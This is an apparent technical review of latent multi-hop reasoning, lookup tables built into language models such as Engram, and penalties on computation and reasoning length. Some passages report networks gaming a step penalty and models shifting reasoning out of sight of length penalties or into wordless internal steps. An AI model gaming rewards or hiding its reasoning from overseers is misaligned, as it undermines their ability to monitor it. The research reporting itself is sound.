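A similar problem arises in language models when a question combines facts, such as "What element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call each fact a hop. A model that must answer immediately has to finish the first hop early enough in the forward pass to leave layers for the second.

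A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that a model worked through both steps if it has stored a direct link between the first item and the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Plenty of text mentions Johansson together with the United States, so a model could answer correctly without knowing the year. The researchers removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text.

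A stricter method uses invented facts, which no earlier text could have combined. Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be harder to combine than facts learned in pretraining, so this test could underestimate how well models combine ordinary knowledge.

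*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) returns to real facts but combines them into questions nobody would write down, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of some metal. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
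| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. For Claude and Gemini, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no more layers. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The Gemini results are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off directly. Greenblatt estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated them.

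The main difficulty was doing the retrievals one after another, rather than missing knowledge. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions, and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it was right 86% of the time when asked for the sum of two facts, which it can look up at the same time. Its accuracy was 7% when asked for the element whose atomic number was such a sum, a question that adds one lookup that can't begin until the sum is ready.

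A shortage of layers alone doesn't explain this either. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions correctly more than 75% of the time. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the intermediate fact correctly but don't use it in later layers. One possible reason is the order in which the network stores facts. If it stores element names in layer 20 but works out Tesla's age only in layer 30, the age arrives too late for the second lookup. The network would need another copy of the element names in a later layer, so a limit on serial steps can increase how much it has to store.

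A model may answer a multi-hop question correctly without reasoning hop by hop. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tried to read the intermediate facts from each layer of Llama 3 on questions the model had answered correctly. For three-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last word around layer 5 on average, but the two intermediate items became readable there only around layers 15 and 18. The model may have linked the question to the answer directly, or the method may have missed earlier traces of the intermediate items.

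### Learning to combine facts

A network can learn to chain facts with enough training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which a transformer learned single facts long before it grokked questions that combined two of them. The delay resembles the one in modular addition. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the model first stores the facts as a table and only later arranges them geometrically.

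Models learn this skill slowly from general pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a prompt gives three people's birth years and matches each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Random guessing among the three years scores 33%. Models scored at least 99% when the prompt gave the year directly. On the two-hop question, only the transformers reached about 50%, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The strongest commercial models, which have more parameters and much more training, do far better.

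### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same group of layers more than once before producing a token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that part of GPT-6 Astra works this way. OpenAI said it had limited the looping so that people could still follow the model's written reasoning.

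In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani (2026) compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written questions, which the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The questions started at different points along one chain of facts that leads from a place to a river, a capital city, its airport, the inventor the airport is named after, and the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

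| Starting point | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

With 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 62% and 70% could easily be due to chance, but Astra's lead over Sol is large. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth...* (2026) reports a similar gap on chains of additions in which each result feeds into the next. The length at which Astra got half of the chains right was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's.

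Extra depth alone probably doesn't account for this, because Subramani puts Astra's serial depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping would also solve the problem of storage order, since a fact that arrives too late for one pass through a layer is available on the next pass. Looping could help with successive sums in the same way. GPT-J forms a sum in layers 14 to 18, so a second addition that depends on the first needs either its own machinery in later layers or another pass through the same ones. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model and not to looping. Outsiders can't distinguish between the two explanations without a version of Astra that lacks the loop.

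Looping also lets a designer penalize depth when a model can choose how many times to repeat a group of layers. If each repetition adds to the penalty, stored results that save a repetition lower it.

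## Lookup memories built into language models

A designer can give a model more storage by building a lookup table into the network, instead of giving it more serial steps by looping. In an ordinary network, stored results and procedures share the same weights, which makes it hard to tell how much computation the storage saves. A separate table has a known size, so researchers can enlarge it, switch it off or use the same parameters for something else, and measure the difference.

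Such tables are meant to save a transformer the work of recognizing familiar phrases over several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, the model's internal state at the last word described a country in the United Kingdom. After five, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and after six, it finally described Diana. The model repeats this work every time the name comes up, so the paper introduces a module, Engram, that looks such phrases up instead.

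### How Engram works

Engram sits inside a few of a model's layers and runs at every token. It replaces each token with a code that ignores capitals and spacing, so "Wales" and "wales" get the same code. If the model has just read "Princess of Wales", Engram then takes the last two codes ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales").

A table with a row for every possible pair of codes would need nearly ten billion rows. Engram uses far fewer by hashing, which means using a fixed formula to turn the codes into a row number, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. Engram therefore uses eight formulas for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, because two phrases that share a row in one table are unlikely to share rows in the others. The remaining clashes seem to matter little. Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*,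 gave the 100,000 most common pairs and triples their own rows in a small model and found no significant improvement.

The 16 rows, joined together, form a vector that is the same wherever the phrase occurs. It may not suit the context, for example because the phrase has several meanings, so Engram scales it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Two learned matrices turn the vector into a key *k* and a value *v*. The gate compares the key with *h*, the network's internal state at that token:

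gate = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

new *h* = *h* + gate × *v*

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, *d* is the number of values in *h*, and Engram rescales *h* and *k* to a standard size before comparing them. By this point *h* contains information from earlier in the text, so the gate can stay near 0 when the stored vector doesn't fit. (The original version also mixes in results from a few earlier tokens.)

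Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows before the network reaches the layer that needs them, and can keep the tables in cheaper memory outside the graphics processor. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the data fetched at 5 kilobytes per token for each layer with an Engram module. When Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, the model ran only 2.8% slower, so a table of that size would barely increase a penalty on running time.

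### Experts or tables

Engram competes for parameters with another way of enlarging a model without slowing it down. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the parameters are therefore idle at any moment:

P_spare = P_total − P_active

The allocation ratio ρ is the share of these spare parameters that belongs to experts, and the rest go into tables:

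idle experts = ρ × P_spare

tables = (1 − ρ) × P_spare

Changing ρ alters neither the total number of parameters nor the computation per token.

Cheng and colleagues trained models with different ratios at two sizes. The larger models had 9.9 billion parameters, with 993 million active, which left 8.9 billion to divide between experts and tables. The loss formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against ρ. It was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 near ρ = 0.8, where the tables held about 1.8 billion parameters. At the lower loss, the model gave the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average. At both sizes, the best share for the tables was 20% to 25%. With about 60% in tables, the models did about as well as with experts alone.

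Cheng and colleagues argue that models at one end of the U do worse because, without tables, the network has to rebuild fixed phrases by computation. At the other end, they argue, a network with too few experts lacks the variety of processing that reasoning from context requires, and they conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime". Because every model in the comparison did the same amount of computation per token, the experiment shows how best to divide storage between phrase vectors and extra subnetworks, but not how much computation a table could save.

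They then trained larger models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on 262 billion tokens. One version replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with 5.7 billion parameters of tables, leaving 55 experts. Another also had 55 experts, but with 18.5 billion parameters of tables.

| Test | Dense, 4.1B | Experts, 26.7B | Experts and tables, 26.7B | Larger tables, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
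| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, the tables helped more with reasoning puzzles than with trivia, although a table of phrases looks better suited to trivia. Some of the differences are small. A three-point gain on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, is about five more problems solved. *Lngram* (2026), another group's paper, also reports better overall performance after replacing a quarter of a model's experts with lookup tables.

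### Lookups in place of early layers

Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved because the lookups do work that would otherwise occupy the early layers. To check this, they took a provisional prediction from each layer. With Engram, these predictions approached the final one sooner, and the difference was largest in the early layers. They also compared the internal states of the two 26.7B models and found that layer 5 of the model with tables most resembled about layer 12 of the model without them. Both models have 30 layers, so on this interpretation the tables act like added depth.

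The best position for the tables fits this account. In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best in layer 2 and became less useful in later layers, where the network had already recognized phrases. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2 because the network had not yet gathered any context for the gate to use.

The figure of seven layers probably overstates the benefit for ordinary text, because the similarity test used only the last tokens of names, where a table of phrases should save the most work. Also, two layers holding similar information doesn't mean the network can do seven more steps of reasoning. After further training on long texts, the model with tables was better at following chains of variable assignments, scoring 87.2% against 77.0% when both models had started from the same loss. That task involves several steps, but Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains on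 long texts to attention, which can cover more distant text because it no longer has to process short phrases.

### Memory layers and experts as storage

Engram can look up only short phrases, whereas a memory layer can use anything the network has computed so far, because it finds rows by comparing the network's internal state with learned keys. Each key has two halves, one from each of two lists of 1,024. The layer finds the best matches in each list and then combines them, which takes about two thousand comparisons instead of the million needed to check every key.

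*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) used this method in place of additional transformer layers. A 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced some of a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with memory layers. The largest gains were on factual questions. Among models built on a 373-million-parameter network, the plain model scored 17.7 on TriviaQA, the model with experts 19.9 and the model with memory layers 28.1, although the model with experts had more parameters in total than the one with memory layers. Their scores on everyday physical reasoning were much closer, at 67.5, 68.9 and 71.2. With 128 billion memory parameters added, a 1.3-billion-parameter network approached the factual accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter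 model trained with ten times the computation.

Three memory layers worked best. All the memory layers shared the same stored vectors, so adding more used no extra storage, but each one replaced a feed-forward layer, and performance eventually fell. This is more direct evidence than Engram's U-shaped curve that storage can't replace all of a network's computation, because here adding memory layers actually removed computation.

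Experts are also a form of storage, since adding idle ones enlarges a model without adding computation per token. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture of Parrots* that experts improve memorization more than reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' models fit this pattern only loosely. The model with experts alone scored 15.8 points higher than the dense model on trivia, but also 13.1 points higher on MATH and 22.9 points higher on the GSM8K word problems. Mathematics also draws on remembered facts and methods, so these scores don't cleanly separate recall from reasoning.

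### How much network a table replaces

In an independent study, *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) measured how many ordinary network parameters a table is worth, using Chorus, a module by Chung and Du that resembles Engram. Chorus also hashes the last two and three tokens, but it adds the result to the network's input and feeds it into attention in every other layer.

Kocur trained plain transformers with 16 million to 550 million parameters and plotted their loss against their size. The curve shows what size of plain model would have the same loss as a given model with Chorus. For example, a 47-million-parameter network with 51 million parameters of Chorus matched a plain model with 61 million. The Chorus parameters therefore lowered the loss as much as adding 14 million parameters to the network would have, so each was equivalent to 0.27 network parameters. In every row below,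 Chorus adds about as many parameters as the network has.

| Network | Plain model with equal loss | Ratio | Network parameters replaced per added parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 21M | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| 47M | 61M | 1.29 | 0.27 |
| 107M | 129M | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| 204M | 242M | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| 349M | 404M | 1.16 | 0.14 |

The tables save computation but make the model's description longer. These Chorus models needed 8% to 19% fewer operations per token in training than plain models with the same loss, but a plain model with the same total number of parameters had a lower loss. The tables would therefore be the better choice if operations were penalized, but not if parameters were.

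The savings from each added parameter fall quickly as the tables grow. For the 47-million-parameter network, 51 million Chorus parameters saved 17% of the operations, 205 million saved 27% and about a billion saved 37%. Even with about a billion Chorus parameters, the network had a higher loss than a plain network with 107 million parameters.

Tuning the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, also removed much of the apparent benefit. Kocur first gave all the models the same rate. It was too low for both kinds of model, but it hurt the plain ones more. After separate searches for the best rate, Chorus's advantage in loss shrank by between 34% and 54%. For the 107-million-parameter network, the ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.20.

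The study is small. Its only training data was Polish text printed before 1918, and its largest network with Chorus had 349 million parameters. The larger networks were also trained on fewer tokens per parameter, which could have made the tables look less useful. Kocur partly ruled this out by training some models for half as long. In three comparisons at similar numbers of tokens per parameter, the larger network still benefited less. Kocur kept the tables' learning rate fixed, and lowering it raised the ratios by 0.02 to 0.07.

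These results are compatible with the gains from Engram. Kocur compared tables with network parameters used on every token, while Cheng and colleagues compared them with experts that most tokens don't use. A table parameter can be a third as useful as a parameter used on every token and still be more useful than a parameter in an additional expert. The two studies also used different modules, languages and kinds of network, so neither can be used to predict how much a table would replace in the other's setting.

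The learning-rate result raises a question about Engram, because Cheng and colleagues used identical training settings for every allocation ratio. If those settings suited the models with tables better, part of the gain came from them. According to Kocur, no earlier study of a learned phrase table had searched for the best learning rate separately at every size before working out how much network the table replaced.

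### Facts in the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large model with Engram tables, on September 10. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion parameters in the network and 196 billion in the tables. The model uses at most 16 billion of the network's parameters per token, so the tables hold about 27% of the spare parameters, slightly more than the best share in the smaller experiments. The tables feed into the second and fifteenth of the model's 40 layers and cover sequences of four tokens as well as two and three.

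When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) switched these tables off in *Let the Gate Decide*, the model's accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Without its tables, Cheng and colleagues' 26.7B model had similarly kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores.

A model trained with tables learns to depend on them, so these tests indicate where it stores facts but don't measure how many facts the tables add. The differences are much smaller between models trained separately with and without tables. On PopQA, the 26.7B model with tables scored only 0.2 points higher than the one with experts alone. In Kocur's quiz of historical facts, Chorus clearly beat a plain network at only one of five sizes, yet without its phrase tables it scored below the plain network at all five. Training seems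 to move facts from the network into the tables, which may free the network for other work. That would explain why Engram raised scores on reasoning puzzles more than on trivia.

Switching off a table can make a model worse even when the table isn't supplying specific content. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) found that an image generator became far worse without its table, with a standard measure of error rising from 4.89 to 115. But the generator didn't favor stored content from the right class of image over content from other classes. Its table appeared to hold general statistics about which small patches of an image go together.

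The gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggest that specific facts matter. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", Chen and colleagues measured a gate of 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model relies most on rows for rare names and least on rows for common phrases. This is the opposite of what the break-even rule for caching would suggest, since a stored result saves more work the more often it is needed. But no calculation could establish that Anthony Burgess wrote *The Pianoplayers*, so storing that fact doesn't replace one. A table can instead save the work of recognizing the phrase and finding what the model has learned about it.

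The tables also need less space than they take up on disk. At eight bits per parameter, they occupy 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files. When Chen and colleagues compressed them to about three bits per parameter, which would shrink them to roughly 80 gigabytes, PopQA accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. At about one bit per parameter, it fell by 3.9 points overall and by 6.2 points for the least-known quarter of the subjects.

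## Penalties on thinking steps

A penalty on computation can only affect a network that can vary how much it computes. In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same layers, so there is nothing for the penalty to reduce. A network can vary its computation if it can repeat a step, stop at an intermediate layer or vary how much reasoning it writes.

### Learning when to stop

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) studies recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. After each update on an input, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1. It stops updating on that input once these values add up to at least 0.99.

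Suppose the values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The total passes 0.99 at the third update, so the number of updates, *N*, is 3. The first two values become weights, and the last update gets the remainder, *R* = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The network's output is the average of its three intermediate outputs with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training minimizes

loss = prediction error + τ × (*N* + *R*)

where τ is the price of computation and *N* + *R* is the "ponder cost", 3.2 in this case. *N* changes only in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so training reduces *R* instead. It does this by raising the earlier halting values, which eventually makes the network stop one update sooner.

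Graves also tried treating each halting value as a probability of stopping and penalizing the expected number of updates, but training produced networks that kept this expected number low while still performing many updates. For example, a network can set its first halting value to 0.98, just under the threshold, the next eight to 0, and the tenth to 1. The expected number of updates is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network performs all ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02, but the network can make the numbers in that output large enough to dominate the weighted average.

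The ponder cost counts updates, regardless of how much each one accomplishes. In one of Graves's tasks, each input gives two bits and a list of up to ten logic gates to apply in order. With the penalty weight τ at 0.01 or below, the networks made almost no errors, and those with the lowest τ used five or six updates, about the average number of gates. Networks with high τ used a single update and did no better than networks without the halting rule, which got at least 20% of sequences wrong and failed much more often when there were more than five gates.

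Graves suspects that some networks learned combined truth tables for several gates, and that five gates may be the most a network can handle in one update. A complete table for five gates has 400,000 cases (100,000 sequences of gates times four pairs of starting bits), and each further gate multiplies that by ten. This would be a clear case of stored results replacing computation steps, but Graves inferred it from error rates and step counts and did not examine the weights.

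For addition, however, the networks gave correct sums for numbers of up to five digits at every penalty tested, and at the largest penalties they used about one update per digit. There are about ten billion pairs of such numbers, but only 200 cases for adding one column (two digits and a possible carry). The penalty seems to have produced an efficient procedure that contains a small table.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, made stopping random. If λₙ is the probability of stopping at step *n* for a network that has got that far, the overall probability of stopping there is

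pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

The loss is the average prediction error under these probabilities, plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities are from a prior that the designer chooses. Banino and colleagues say that this term encourages exploration and doesn't explicitly minimize the number of steps. It is zero when the stopping times match the prior. But if a network always stops at the same step, the term adds a fixed penalty for each step. Stopping one step later adds about 0.105β to the loss with a prior that averages ten steps, and about 2.3β with one that averages 1.1 steps.

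On a parity task, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in a list of 64 entries was odd. It averaged about three steps with the ten-step prior and couldn't solve the task with the 1.1-step prior. Another network, trained on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries, was almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96 and increased its steps to about five, which is good evidence that it had learned a procedure rather than a lookup table. But the method isn't always reliable. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that PonderNet-style training on binary addition often collapsed to a nearly fixed number of steps.

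A network with ordinary layers can save computation through early exit. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) describes a rule that makes a prediction from an intermediate layer and accepts it if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the token continues to the next layer. Adding this rule to a trained network skips layers without changing the weights, so it can't make the network store more results. Training would have to reward early confidence to do that.

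Checking whether to exit requires turning an internal state into a prediction, which takes about as much computation as five layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model studied in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026). If that model checks once and an exit skips ten layers, the rule saves computation only when more than a third of tokens exit. Skipped layers also leave gaps in the stored states used to process later tokens. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* fills these gaps by copying the last computed state into the skipped layers, which introduces some error.

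### Paying for every token of reasoning

For language models that reason in writing, the usual penalty is on length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct answer a reward of

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same question, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. A long correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, and the length of a wrong answer doesn't affect its reward.

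With α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on the MATH test fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α = 0.2, its reasoning on AIME, a much harder competition, fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by two points. Some of the shortening came from reinforcement learning itself, since answers also got shorter with α = 0. Compared with training at α = 0, α = 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on easy GSM8K word problems but only 22% on AIME.

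Arora and Zanette also prove that the penalty need not reduce accuracy, but their proof assumes that the model's response to each question can be set independently, as in a lookup table. The shortest correct response is usually just the answer, so the proof allows for a model that has memorized all the answers and no longer reasons.

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, penalize tokens more on questions that the model finds easy:

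reward = correct − β × length × max(share solved, 1/*K*)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the share solved comes from *K* attempts at the same question. If *K* is 16, a token on a question the model always solves carries 16 times the penalty of a token on one it never solves. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model limited to 4,096 tokens per answer.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
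|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 51% | 3,309 | 2,107 |
| AIME | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |

The gains on the two harder tests are probably larger than the real benefit. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off many of its answers.

The penalty worked even though β was only 0.0000001, probably because of an effect that Arora and Zanette describe when explaining their own method. Many training methods, including the one Xiang and colleagues used, divide the differences in reward among attempts at a question by their spread. When all the attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so dividing by the spread makes even a tiny penalty count as much as a large one. Arora and Zanette left this division out because it shortened answers too fast and accuracy collapsed. The size of β can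 therefore be a poor guide to how strongly training favors short answers.

A fixed penalty per token can also raise a model's average reward while making it less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test on a 1-billion-parameter model that already wrote short solutions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. Training cut the average GSM8K solution from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By my arithmetic, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the token penalty fell by more than the reward for correct answers did.

 

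Continued training with a length penalty can remove a model's reasoning altogether. In *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was stable for the first 200 training steps, but after 600 steps its thinking section was shrinking to zero tokens and its accuracy had begun to fall. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute such losses of accuracy mainly to poor training technique. With better technique and the simplest penalty, a cap on length, they cut output by more than 70% and still exceeded the accuracy of earlier shortening methods.

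Moderate shortening can even improve accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained several models with length penalties of different strengths and often found the highest accuracy at an intermediate length, in both mathematics and programming. One model got 24.7% of AIME 2024 attempts right with about 6,600 tokens each. Without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens per attempt and got 19.5% right. As responses got longer, the model's most common answer to a question was right more often, but its individual attempts also differed from that answer more often.

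Models trained to write less on mathematics partly carry this over to other subjects. *Leash* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on general science and knowledge questions after training it on mathematics. With a target length of 12,000 tokens, the model wrote 16.9% less and scored 1.3 points higher. With a target of 8,000, it wrote about 29% less but scored slightly lower. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, also trained only on mathematics and found that answers in other subjects became shorter, with equal or better scores.

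However, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that allowing more reasoning in training can keep improving accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problems after accuracy on the familiar kind has stopped rising. A designer who picks the shortest reasoning length that works on familiar problems may therefore lose accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### What replaces the missing text

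Much of the missing text was probably redundant. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut off models' reasoning partway and asked for an answer. Keeping only the first three-quarters barely lowered accuracy, and some wrong answers became right. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes mainly the steps that do little to raise the model's probability of the correct answer. This shortened reasoning by 56.3% and improved accuracy by 4.3%.

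Xiang and colleagues looked for redundancy by counting phrases before and after training. Repeated phrases and calculations fell from 269 per answer to 126, or 47% of the earlier count, which they take as evidence that the penalty removes redundant work. But the answers also shrank to 49% of their earlier length, so repetition fell only slightly more than length did. Planning phrases fell to 45% of their earlier count, although Xiang and colleagues describe planning as relatively preserved. Only checking, which fell to 34%, and backtracking, which fell to 38%, clearly fell by more than length did.

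Text after the model reaches the solution is easier to interpret, since the model doesn't need it to find the answer. *ConPress* (2026), which shortens reasoning by a different method, reduced this text more than the text before the solution. But the earlier text also shrank, and a model might have replaced that part with something else.

One possibility is that the model does more computation in each forward pass. In a written parity calculation, a model can record the result after every second bit instead of every bit, so each token must combine two new bits with the previous result. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) explains that, with such partial chains, larger jumps take more data to learn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, prove that for some logical problems the training signal shrinks exponentially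 as skipped steps force the model to combine more facts at once. A model trained with a length penalty may therefore learn to merge two steps but not ten. Merging can also make a model less robust. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a model's accuracy on inputs from an unfamiliar distribution fell as it learned to do more of its written steps internally.

A model can also move computation to a place where the penalty doesn't apply. After the training in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), a model planned in its thinking section and did the concrete calculations in its final answer. A penalty on the thinking section alone would not count those calculations.

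The clearest evidence of such a move comes from *LatentChem* (2026), where a chemistry model could take extra internal steps that produced no words. During reinforcement learning, it stopped writing out its reasoning, although nothing penalized length. Performance generally fell when the researchers replaced the early internal steps with random noise, and the model resumed writing out its reasoning when they allowed it fewer internal steps. The reasoning had moved into the internal steps, but the model still had to do it for each question. An ordinary language model doesn't have these extra steps, so the result doesn't carry over directly to length penalties.

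None of these experiments shows whether length penalties make models recall results that they used to derive. Arora and Zanette trained for only 100 steps on 3,200 problems, and responses also became shorter on new problems, so newly memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. But the model could have come to rely more on facts and partial results already in its weights. A better test would penalize length while training on a fixed set of problems, then compare accuracy on those problems and on new ones of equal difficulty, with little or no written reasoning allowed. Higher accuracy on the training problems would suggest recall, while equal accuracy would suggest that the model had learned a procedure or that its original reasoning included unnecessary text.

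### Work done at earlier tokens

A transformer can also compute information before the token where it is used. When it processes a token, it stores internal states that it can read through attention at later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations for why these states help later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token because it will be useful at a later one, even if it doesn't help the current prediction. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

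To separate preparation from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues changed how training assigns credit. Ordinarily, an error at token 50 adjusts the weights partly through their effect on the states stored at token 10, so the model learns to store information there that will help later. In what they call myopic training, the model can still read the state from token 10, but an error at token 50 adjusts the weights only through their effect on the processing at token 50. If breadcrumbs are enough, a myopic model should do about as well as an ordinary one.

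They first built a task that requires preparation. Each position *n* in a sequence has a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the model must output xₙ. If it is on, which happens with probability *p*, the model must output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can calculate one sine at each position in its first layer, then add the last ten in its second. If it doesn't calculate the sines in advance, it has to calculate all ten in a single layer. The table gives the loss divided by *p*. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

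| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues could also read sin(10xₙ) from the first layer of the ordinary models at position *n*, where it does not help with the current output. The models calculated it every time even at *p* = 1%, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use it.

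Whether preparing the sines in advance saves computation depends on *p*, the probability that the switch is on. Preparing takes one sine per position, while calculating them on demand takes ten whenever the switch is on. At *p* = 100%, preparing takes a tenth as many calculations, but at 1% it takes ten times as many, so a penalty on total calculations would favor waiting until they are needed. Waiting would not reduce a standard transformer's computation, which is fixed per position.

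Ordinary language requires much less preparation, at least in small models. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on short passages of web text. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model did better at the beginning of a text, where it didn't have to prepare for later tokens, and then fell behind.

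Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upward. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap could come from incomplete adjustment to the new rule. Even the largest is very small by current standards. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the task also matters. Its models mostly planned only a few tokens ahead on one kind of artificial text, but much further on a path-finding task that can be solved by working backwards.

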